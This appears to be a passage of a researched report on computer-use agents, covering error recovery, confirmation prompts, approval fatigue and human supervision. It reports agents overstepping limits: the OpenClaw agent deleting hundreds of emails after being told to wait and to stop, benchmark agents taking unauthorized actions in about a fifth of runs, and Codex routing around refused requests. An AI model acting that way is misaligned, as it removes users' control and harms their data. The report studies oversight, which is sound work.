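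Search is better suited to finding things than to changing them. The invoice agent can safely open three menus to find the billing page, but it shouldn't save three different addresses to see which one is right. WebOperator, a program by Dihan and colleagues, therefore favors reversible actions early and postpones those that change saved records. Before returning to an earlier page, it tests the route in a second browser tab and abandons the attempt if a page no longer matches the one it recorded. With GPT-4o, it completed 54.6% of the tasks on WebArena's mock websites.

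### Training on mistakes

Agents learn mostly from successful runs, so they get little practice at recovering from mistakes. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect with GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark of 1,216 cases based on agents' own failures. As in the test by Hu and colleagues, an agent takes over after the mistake and has to finish the task. In this benchmark, it takes over at most five steps after the mistake.

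| Model | Finished from one step after the error | From five steps after | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 44.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 46.1% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 37.2% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| RoTS-32B | 41.8% | 33.2% | 58.8% |

Adding Jedi-7B, a small model that locates where to click, barely changed how often GPT-5.1 detected an error but made the agent far more likely to finish the task. So an agent can detect a mistake and still be unable to fix it. Most of these rates are higher than those Hu and colleagues reported, probably because the tasks were shorter and the mistakes more recent.

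The researchers trained their own model, RoTS-32B, on synthetic trajectories. Agents attempted 20,000 tasks, and the software arranged the attempts at each task into a tree. In successful attempts, it looked for points where the agent often chose badly and branched off there to collect new mistakes. In failed attempts, it returned to the mistake and had a model try to recover, with advice from other attempts. The final training set had 800,000 steps, a tenth of which involved reflecting on an error.

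RoTS-32B completed 47.4% of OSWorld's tasks on average, and 33.8% of the tasks were completed in all four of its runs. For OpenCUA-32B, an open model of the same size, the figures were 34.1% and 15.5%. Much of that advantage could come from differences in training data unrelated to error recovery, so a smaller experiment is more informative on that question. Bu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 steps, a tenth of which showed how to correct an error. Its success rate was 16.1% when the corrected mistakes were made by people and 18.8% when they were made by agents.

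More practice at reflection isn't always better. In another version of the experiment, the success rate was 21.4% when 10% of the training steps involved reflection, but 14.8% when 30% did, which was worse than with no reflection at all. The full-size models also sometimes spent steps on needless reflection.

Hu and colleagues found that training also helped on longer tasks. Training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on successful repairs raised its recovery rate from 0.35% to 10.33%, whereas a similar amount of training on error-free runs left it at 0.35%. The model trained on repairs still never recovered from a mistake made 20 or more steps earlier.

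### Letting the user repair the plan

The user can help the agent repair a mistake. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shows the user the agent's plan as a list of completed and pending steps. A user who sees a problem can edit a pending step, type an instruction or mark the right button on a screenshot. The program then proposes a change to the pending steps, and the agent continues once the user approves it.

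Plover doesn't undo completed steps. It continues from the current state with a better plan. If the invoice agent has already overwritten the warehouse address, the user has to add a step that puts the old address back, but can do so without restarting the task.

Venkatesan and colleagues ran Plover on 38 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier tests. Without help, Plover fell short on 26 of them. In a second run of those tasks, with a person stepping in, Plover completed 17 fully and six partially, with an average of 2.04 interventions per task. That person was the paper's first author, who knew the program well, so they treat the result as an upper bound. They also didn't rerun the 26 tasks without help, although Plover would probably have succeeded at some of them on a second try.

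Typical interventions were short, such as a sentence telling the agent to use the supplier menu on the left. They worked best when the mistake was confined to one place, like a wrong menu or a misread dialog. Three tasks still failed. In two of them, the agent started with a bad plan, and by the time the user stepped in, the mistakes had spread through too many later steps for a local repair to work.

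## Which actions should wait for the user's approval, and does asking work?

An agent should wait for the user's approval before any consequential action, which in the invoice task means saving the new address and sending the reply. Asking prevents some mistakes, but agents sometimes act without asking, and people often approve requests they have only skimmed. In an August 2026 experiment, people who had to approve every action still let through 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

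### Operator's four safeguards

OpenAI gave the first full statement of this approach in January 2025, when it released Operator and described four safeguards. Operator was supposed to pause for a confirmation, in which the user approved a specific action, before it submitted an order or sent an email. In a takeover, the user operated the agent's browser directly, for example to type a password or card number, and Operator took no screenshots of what the user entered. Operator declined some tasks altogether, such as banking transactions and decisions on job applications. On email and financial sites, it ran in "watch mode", which required the user to supervise.

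A user who gave Operator the invoice task would therefore have signed in to both sites by hand, kept the page open while the agent was in the mailbox, and approved two actions.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company set limits on its agent by rating tasks and actions on how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Buying the wrong shoes would annoy the user, so Operator had to ask before completing a purchase. It refused to trade stocks because the risk was too high.

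OpenAI also measured how often the model made mistakes without these safeguards. On 100 prompts resembling everyday requests, such as purchases and email management, it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were potentially severe or hard to reverse:

- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It removed labels from emails in bulk, in two separate cases.
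- It set a medication reminder for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

Five serious errors in 100 tasks is a rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but the company didn't explain how it measured this. In a separate test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test in May with a version of Operator based on its o3 model. The rate rose to 94%, and the new version asked before every financial transaction in the test set.

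The model was trained to ask for these confirmations, but it failed to ask in 6–8% of cases. Watch mode relied less on the model's judgment because Operator paused automatically whenever the user became inactive or left the page. These figures don't measure what the user did next, and a confirmation stops a misaddressed email only if the agent asks and the user notices the wrong name.

### What products require now

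Current products differ in how much they leave to the user. ChatGPT's agent mode replaced Operator and kept most of its safeguards. In mid-2026, OpenAI still listed confirmations for high-impact actions, refusals, and a watch mode on certain sites.

The desktop agent in OpenAI's Codex app has looser rules. It asks before it uses each app, and the user can choose "Always allow" to stop further requests for that app. OpenAI says only that the agent "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions. The agent can't approve the computer's security prompts. OpenAI advises users to stay present when a task involves payments, passwords or account settings, but doesn't enforce this as Operator's watch mode did on sensitive sites.

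Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

| Mode | What happens before an action |
|---|---|
| Manually approve | Claude asks the user each time, though the user can allow everything on a site |
| Automatically approve | Claude checks the action for safety, blocks it if it looks unsafe, and asks the user when needed |
| Skip all approvals | Claude doesn't pause, and nothing checks the action |

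Some rules apply in every mode. Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorizations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. It may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete emails and files, even if the user wants it to.

Sending an email is on neither list. In the automatic mode, which is the default in the newer side panel, Claude checks for dangers such as data theft or hidden instructions in a web page. A reply that goes to the right supplier but gives the wrong address involves neither, so it would probably pass. Anthropic recommends that users supervise Claude closely or switch to manual approval for tasks involving money, important files or messages sent in their name. Operator was supposed to ask before sending any email, but Claude users on the default setting may have to switch to manual approval to get that protection.

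### The inbox incident

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, after she had told it to wait. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added, "don't action until I tell you to." In this case, OpenClaw ran typed commands instead of clicking on a screen.

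The agent had followed this kind of request well on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more. The instruction to wait disappeared in the process. One of the agent's commands included the note "Nuclear option" and a plan to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

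At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept going. She had to run to the Mac mini where it was working. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterward that it stopped only when she killed every process on the machine. The figure of hundreds of emails comes from OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI incident database entry.

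Three separate things went wrong, and each has a different remedy.

The agent lost Yue's instruction when the software compacted, or shortened, the conversation containing it. Testing on the small inbox couldn't reveal the problem because it never triggered compaction. Better memory would make this rarer, but the user would still depend on the model to keep the instruction and obey it.

No software barrier enforced Yue's instruction either. The agent was able to delete email throughout, so the limit depended on the model following her instruction. A limit enforced in software holds whatever the model does. If the mail connection had refused every deletion without a separate approval from Yue, the emails would still have been there even if the agent had forgotten her instruction.

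Yue also could not stop the agent from her phone. The messages she sent did not end the process, and the deletions continued while she ran to another machine that had a working stop control.

Afterward the agent apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise was also just text in a conversation.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Yue's case was unusual in scale, but agents often do things the user hasn't authorized. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in October in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The researchers, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. They turned these into 286 tasks in mock environments, covering areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare.

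Each task has what the researchers call an authorization contract:

A = ( I, C, O )

Each task has a user instruction, a set of criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user has not authorized. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any action on that list, whether or not it completes the task or causes harm. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts the user's sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. By the same standard, an invoice agent that also changed the supplier's delivery address would exceed its authority, even if the new address were correct.

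The test did not block unauthorized actions, so it measured how well agents respect limits on their own. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at low and high reasoning effort, each in three agent programs. These 24 combinations produced 6,864 runs, in which the agents worked mostly through software tools instead of a screen.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its setups to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. The rate was almost the same among the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1% of which included an unauthorized action. More reasoning made little difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

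The agents were also not much more careful when the stakes were higher. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped 17.9% of the time when the action would directly harm safety or privacy and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures from their surroundings (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A safety check designed mainly to detect attacks would therefore miss many of the cases where agents overstep.

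Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to take an unauthorized action in one of them. That rate is probably too high for everyday use, because they built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped. However, counting only the unauthorized actions listed in advance and using mostly short tasks may have lowered the rate. Another model judged the runs, but it agreed with a person on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

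Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of runs where they didn't. Consulting the user was still linked to less overstepping after adjusting for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of task. This doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping, since an agent may ask more readily in situations where it would have behaved well anyway.

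The "user" in this experiment was also a language model, following a nearly fixed script. It approved proposals within the task and refused unauthorized ones. Unlike real people, it never got tired or clicked "Allow" without reading.

### Do people read the requests?

The main objection to confirmations is that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and attributes it to repeatedly clicking "approve".

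In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use AI agents to build software how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
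| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

The respondents were probably less careful than these answers suggest. In answer to another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, although fewer than half had said they read the requests carefully. The respondents were also volunteers from the software industry, who should understand the requests better than most people.

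They were more careful with some requests than others. About three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. More than half (58.9%) said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

Records of actual behavior suggest that the problem is worse than people report. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands, and Hyrax reported that participants caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught 89%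 of the same commands.

Anthropic sells that reviewer. Programming commands are also harder for most people to judge than emails. Still, the decline within a session fits what the practitioners described. Even the early rate of 17% is low, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people outside the software industry on more familiar actions. In August, they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed the same 18 actions to each of them. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

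One group of participants approved or denied every action. In another, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant to decide. The last group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| | Asked about every action | Screened first by a model | Own rules |
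|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved, when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreaching actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Some of the approvals in the table were reasonable. Of the people asked about every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many users would welcome it. Without that action, their approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that they were traveling. So people distinguished between the actions, but about a third of them still approved the lounge pass and the reading of private messages.

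The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. Yan recruited some of this group separately at the end, so assignment to groups wasn't fully random. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is poor evidence that approval requests work.

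Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent approval requests can also drive users of OpenAI's programming agent to remove the safeguard. Some switch to a mode without any restrictions, while others write rules that are far too broad, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python".

### What the two weak points add up to

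A simple calculation combines the agent's failures to ask with the user's failures to notice. Let r be the share of harmful mistakes for which the agent asks first, and c the share of those requests that the user refuses. The share of mistakes that confirmation stops is then

stopped = r × c

Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. If its users had refused 60% of bad requests, as Yan's participants did when asked about everything, confirmation would have stopped about 55% of harmful mistakes (0.92 × 0.60). If they had refused only 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's test, it would have stopped about 13%.

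OpenAI's figure of 90% would require users to have caught 0.90 / 0.92 ≈ 98% of the mistakes they were shown. The figure is probably based mostly on how often the agent asked, and on the assumption that users then made the right choice.

The results are only rough because the rates come from different agents and different kinds of mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the agent is as likely to ask before a wrong action as before a right one. But it separates the agent's failure to ask from the user's failure to catch a mistake, and these need different solutions. Enforcing the pause in software can raise r to nearly 1. With Yan's participants, that would increase the share of mistakes stopped only from 55% to 60%, because most of the remaining mistakes are ones the user fails to catch when asked. In the inbox incident, the agent didn't ask at all, so r was zero and Yue couldn't intervene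 until she saw the deletions happening.

### Fewer and clearer requests

People who favor confirmation can reply that most products ask badly. They propose asking rarely, showing exactly what will happen, and having software outside the model block the action until the user approves.

One reason to ask rarely is that approvals take time. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. An average OSWorld task takes about 30 calls, so approving each one at that pace would take about four minutes, while a person can do the median task in about two.

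The invoice task needs only two approval requests, one for each consequential action. But if the website saves each field automatically, the agent has to make the first request before it types the address.

There is some evidence that people take rarer and more substantial requests more seriously. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual requests, though plans may just need changing more often. Making fewer requests may not help much by itself. In Yan's study, people who saw ten requests approved slightly more overreach than people who saw eighteen, although a session of about 11 minutes may be too short for fatigue to make a difference.

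The wording of the request determines which errors the user can catch. "Save changes on the supplier's website?" doesn't show the address, so the user can't see that it is wrong. A better request would show the old address, the new one and where the agent found it, such as an email signature from last year. For the reply, it would show the recipient's full email address and the complete text. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that requests indicate whether the user can undo the action. Since many people check only one part of a request, the recipient or the changed value should be the most prominent.

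Detailed requests aren't enough, though. The requests in Yan's study described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and participants still approved 40% of the overreaching actions. They had to judge whether an action belonged to the task. A user who knows the right name or address may find it easier to spot a wrong one, but Yan didn't test that.

The software should also copy these details from the form or message itself, since an agent that is wrong about what it has done can also describe its next action wrongly. The approval should cover only the version the user saw. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, points out that there can be a short delay between checking an action and carrying it out. If the recipient changes during that delay, the agent should have to ask again.

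### Enforcing the pause

A pause for approval is easiest to enforce when the agent works through a connector, because the software can identify a request such as sending an email by name and hold it until the user approves. OpenAI does this for some actions in Codex. According to its *Agent approvals & security*, a connected tool marked as destructive always requires approval, even if another label makes it look harmless.

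A rule for a category of tools works only if the tools are categorized correctly. Yan built software that uses a language model to sort tools into categories based on their names and descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to serve as a security barrier by itself.

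Clicks are harder to control because the software that moves the mouse handles a click on "Send" and a click on "Cancel" as the same action at different coordinates. The accessibility tree can often supply the button's label, but a label like "Continue" doesn't specify what the button does.

The user can avoid this difficulty by limiting what the agent can do. For the invoice task, the agent could use a mail connector that can read messages and save drafts but can't send them. Even if the agent forgot its instructions or misjudged the risk, it couldn't send anything. The user would only need to click once to send the draft, on the screen that already shows the recipient and the text.

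However, enforced limits can still allow changes the user didn't ask for. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which its access allowed. Similarly, an agent with permission to edit the supplier's billing page could change the payment details along with the address, unless the software checks individual fields.

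A refusal can also block one action but leave the agent free to try another route. After another practitioner turned down several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on a different way. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits he had set. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. If the user refuses to let the invoice agent email the supplier, it shouldn't send the same message through the contact form on the supplier's website.

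A stop button should also work independently of the model, by ending the agent's process or cutting off its access to the account rather than sending a message the model must read and obey. It should be available wherever the user can assign work. Claude's users, for example, can assign it tasks from a phone, so they need to be able to stop it from there too.

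## What do people catch when they watch the agent live?

People who watch an agent live catch some of its mistakes, mainly those that look wrong on the screen and those the agent stops to ask about. In a 2025 experiment, people supervising OpenAI's Operator avoided an average of about 85% of manipulative website designs, compared with 72% when they did the tasks themselves, though much of that gain probably came from the agent. In everyday use, many people don't watch at all.

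### What watching requires

Suppose the invoice agent has found the wrong new address and is about to save it on the supplier's website. To prevent the mistake, the user has to be looking at the screen at that moment, understand that the agent is editing the billing details, recognize that the address is wrong, and stop the agent before it clicks "Save". If the user manages each of these 80% of the time, and they don't affect one another, the chance of preventing the mistake is

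0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The 80% figure is hypothetical, but a user who is fairly good at every part of the job could still miss more than half of the mistakes.

People often have little time to step in. An agent that sends several clicks at once may type the address and save it within a second or two. Seeing the mistake also isn't enough if the stop control doesn't work, as Summer Yue found in the inbox incident.

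A user who knows the firm's new address can see at a glance that the one in the form is wrong. A user watching live could therefore catch some of the wrong decisions that agents seldom notice themselves, as long as the user knows the right answer and the mistake appears on the screen.

Longer tasks give the user much more to keep track of. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user has to judge each step while remembering the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the user originally wanted. The agent also produces text and actions faster than most people can read them. Theirs is a position paper that draws heavily on decades of research on people who supervise machines.

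### The older research on automation

The classic account of people supervising automation is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which examines the operators of industrial plants. Engineers automated the plants partly because they considered people unreliable, then asked the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. This was harder than running the plant by hand. The operators also got less practice, so they were less prepared to take over when they had to.

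Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies that go back to 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on something where very little happens. An agent can take longer than that to finish a task. A browser agent gives its user more to look at than a steady dial does, but most of what it does is harmless reading and typing.

People also monitor a system less carefully once it has worked well for a long time, which researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. But participants whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This matters for computer-use agents because people usually delegate a task so that they can do something else.

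People get worse at catching a system's mistakes as it becomes more reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots, describes operators who come to trust a system too much because it fails only once in 10 million hours of use. Computer-use agents fail far more often, so their users have more reason than pilots to stay alert. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand. If the same holds for agents, users will watch less carefully as the agents improve and catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

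Someone who only watches also loses track of what the system is doing. Endsley and Kiris called this the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995. The watcher's understanding, which researchers call situation awareness, fades and takes time to rebuild. Bainbridge described plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A user who takes over halfway through the invoice task has much less to learn, but still has to find out which account is open and whether the agent has saved the form.

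Forcing people to pay attention is difficult. Some plants required staff to write down readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operator's watch mode had a similar weakness, because it couldn't detect whether a user who stayed on the page was following the work.

In other ways, the user of a browser agent is better off than a plant operator. Bainbridge thought that nobody could check a plant's computer in real time, because it weighed more factors than a person could, and faster. The user, however, could do the invoice task without the agent. The user can also usually leave a half-completed billing form while working out what went wrong, whereas a pilot has to keep the aircraft flying.

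### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang and colleagues tested human supervision with the same 16 manipulative designs they had used on agents working alone. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

The study showed participants a recording of Operator, with its written plan beside its actions on the screen. Using a recording instead of a live run avoided long waits and differences between runs. Participants could pause the recording. The study counted letting it play on as approval and skipping the rest as an objection.

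Everyone avoided four of the designs, both when working alone and when supervising the agent: extra steps, too many options, false deadlines and messages meant to shame them. The table shows the other twelve, and what Operator did alone in the earlier test.

| Design | People alone | People supervising | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice that leads somewhere unexpected | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided |
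| Important details hidden until later | 70.0% | 100% | Avoided |
| A layout that steers the choice | 90.9% | 100% | Avoided |
| Emotional wording or images | 83.3% | 100% | Avoided |
| Repeated interruptions | 83.3% | 100% | Avoided |
| Claims that a product is scarce or popular | 90.9% | 100% | Avoided |
| Misleading claims about what others chose | 100% | 90.9% | Avoided |
| A harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% | Asked the user |
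| A trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% | Asked the user |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% | Asked the user |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% | Asked the user |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% | Asked the user |

Supervisors did better on ten designs, the same on four and worse on two. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, which seems to include the four ties. The results for single designs are rough because each rate comes from only about eleven people, so one person changes it by about nine percentage points.

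The last column makes the improvement look less impressive. Operator avoided 11 of the designs when it worked alone. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, a supervisor who approved everything without looking would have avoided them too. The actual supervisors averaged 98% on these designs, compared with 90% for people working alone. That difference accounts for nearly half of the overall gain, and it could have arisen without any contribution from the supervisors.

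The other five designs are a better test, because Operator had stopped and left the decision to the user. Supervisors avoided them 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone, but still fell for them almost half the time. On the registration task, three quarters of supervisors signed up. Some people who did the tasks alone had explained that websites normally require an account.

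Watching may not explain the better choices either. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it. Otherwise they mostly accepted what it did until something unexpected happened, such as Operator skipping the terms and conditions. They often ended the task at that point, which counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they had never noticed it. Stopping whenever something looks odd is a sensible precaution, but the user then has to finish the task.

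### What the supervisors missed

The participants tended to look only at what the agent was working on, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunneling. Four admitted that they had paid attention only to the product Operator selected and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. Two more checked only the tab the agent had opened. One participant accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and decided they might be too small. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

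In the invoice task, a supervisor might check every line of the new address and miss the pre-ticked data-sharing box below it.

The display added to the difficulty. Eight participants described switching between the written plan and the screen, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not the reasons for them, and guessing left them less attention for the website. One assumed that Operator had picked the cheapest product and asked the researchers whether that was right.

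Participants also said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. That difference is small enough to be chance. Even if it is real, it might not reflect tunneling, because a person who watches an agent avoid a trap has less reason to notice the trap. The interviews are stronger evidence of tunneling than these percentages.

People probably supervise agents less well in real use than this experiment suggests. The participants were on a video call with a researcher for about an hour and had nothing else to do, the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitor well. They could also pause the recording, so they were under less pressure to act before the next step. However, each website contained a manipulative design, and people may be better at spotting an agent's ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong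 name.

### Who watches in practice

The best evidence on everyday habits comes from software workers who use coding agents. They understand their agents better than most people do, but code is harder to follow than a web form, so their habits may not carry over to someone who uses an agent for email.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers rarely watched their agents in real time. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who looked usually just glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was partly because the developers split their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly and that were easy to check at the end.

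Several people did notice when a run or conversation was unusually long, and took it as a sign of trouble. This is reasonable because failing agents tend to work longer, but it misses quick, confident mistakes.

Even when the developers spotted a problem during a run, they often couldn't fix it. One said that giving the agent the right information didn't get it back on track, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Restarting mostly wastes time when the agent is writing code, but an agent working in email may already have sent something.

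Salerno and colleagues also asked about these habits in their survey on permission requests, again letting respondents choose several answers.

| How they oversee the agent | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
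| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

Many people evidently vary how closely they watch the agent. Someone may let it run on a small job but follow every change on an important one. Of those surveyed, 70.1% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and 31.8% said they relaxed after the agent had performed reliably several times. Deadlines also affect how closely people watch. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything."

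Following along also takes away some of the benefit of delegating. Of the respondents, 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because they were short on time, tired or overloaded with information. One interviewee felt that reading it too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user.

Usage records partly support these accounts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

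Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed. That is plausible, but part of the increase may come from mistakes that a new user would have stopped by refusing approval and an experienced user has to stop by interrupting. We also can't tell from the records how many mistakes nobody noticed. By Claude's own classification, about 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

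Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough to watch, but the longest 0.1% had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Some people do other things even during shorter waits. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

### Looking without recognizing

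Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment, reported in October 2026, showing that people can review an agent's work and still miss its faults. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed an automatic check on two, and passed the check despite a hidden defect on the other two. The researchers warned participants that the check covered only the basics. Participants examined the code after the agent had written it, so they had much more time than someone watching a live screen.

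Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They went beyond the required check in 65 cases, so laziness doesn't explain the low number, but often they just reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they saw the evidence and didn't realize what it meant. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

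Users watching live also can't catch a mistake if the evidence never appears on the screen. A user who watches the invoice agent save the right address in the warehouse form will see a correct address and a "Saved" message. To notice the mistake, the user has to read the form's heading or ask to see the billing page.

Recognizing a defect also took time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time went into the repair, but a user who needs even one minute to think has to pause a live agent first.

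A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one successful task came in between. This fits the older research on complacency, but only six people faced a hidden defect after an intervening success, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, people did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one.

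### Does the live view itself help?

No published experiment appears to have given only some participants a live view of a browser agent and counted the mistakes each group caught. Tang and colleagues compared people supervising an agent with people who had no agent, so their results can't separate the effect of watching from the effect of Operator's own caution and its requests for confirmation.

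The closest comparison is in *Task-State Governance* (October 2026), in which 37 people supervised replays of an agent's work through both a chat-style display and a console that showed the state of the task and the points the agent could return to. They rated their trust at 5.54 with the console and 4.36 with the chat, and their control over recovery at 5.56 and 4.63. This suggests that people prefer seeing the state of the task to reading messages about it. But they could supervise the agent with either display, and the ratings measure how they felt rather than what they caught.

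People in an earlier study of a phone agent, *DroidRetriever* (2025), likewise said a progress display made them feel more in control. Even when nothing had gone wrong, several valued knowing they could interrupt and take over at any time. At least one also wanted to be able to skip alerts and let the agent run.

Those feelings matter to users, but they are weak evidence that a display helps people catch mistakes. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed the defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

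## Can the user rely on a record read afterwards?

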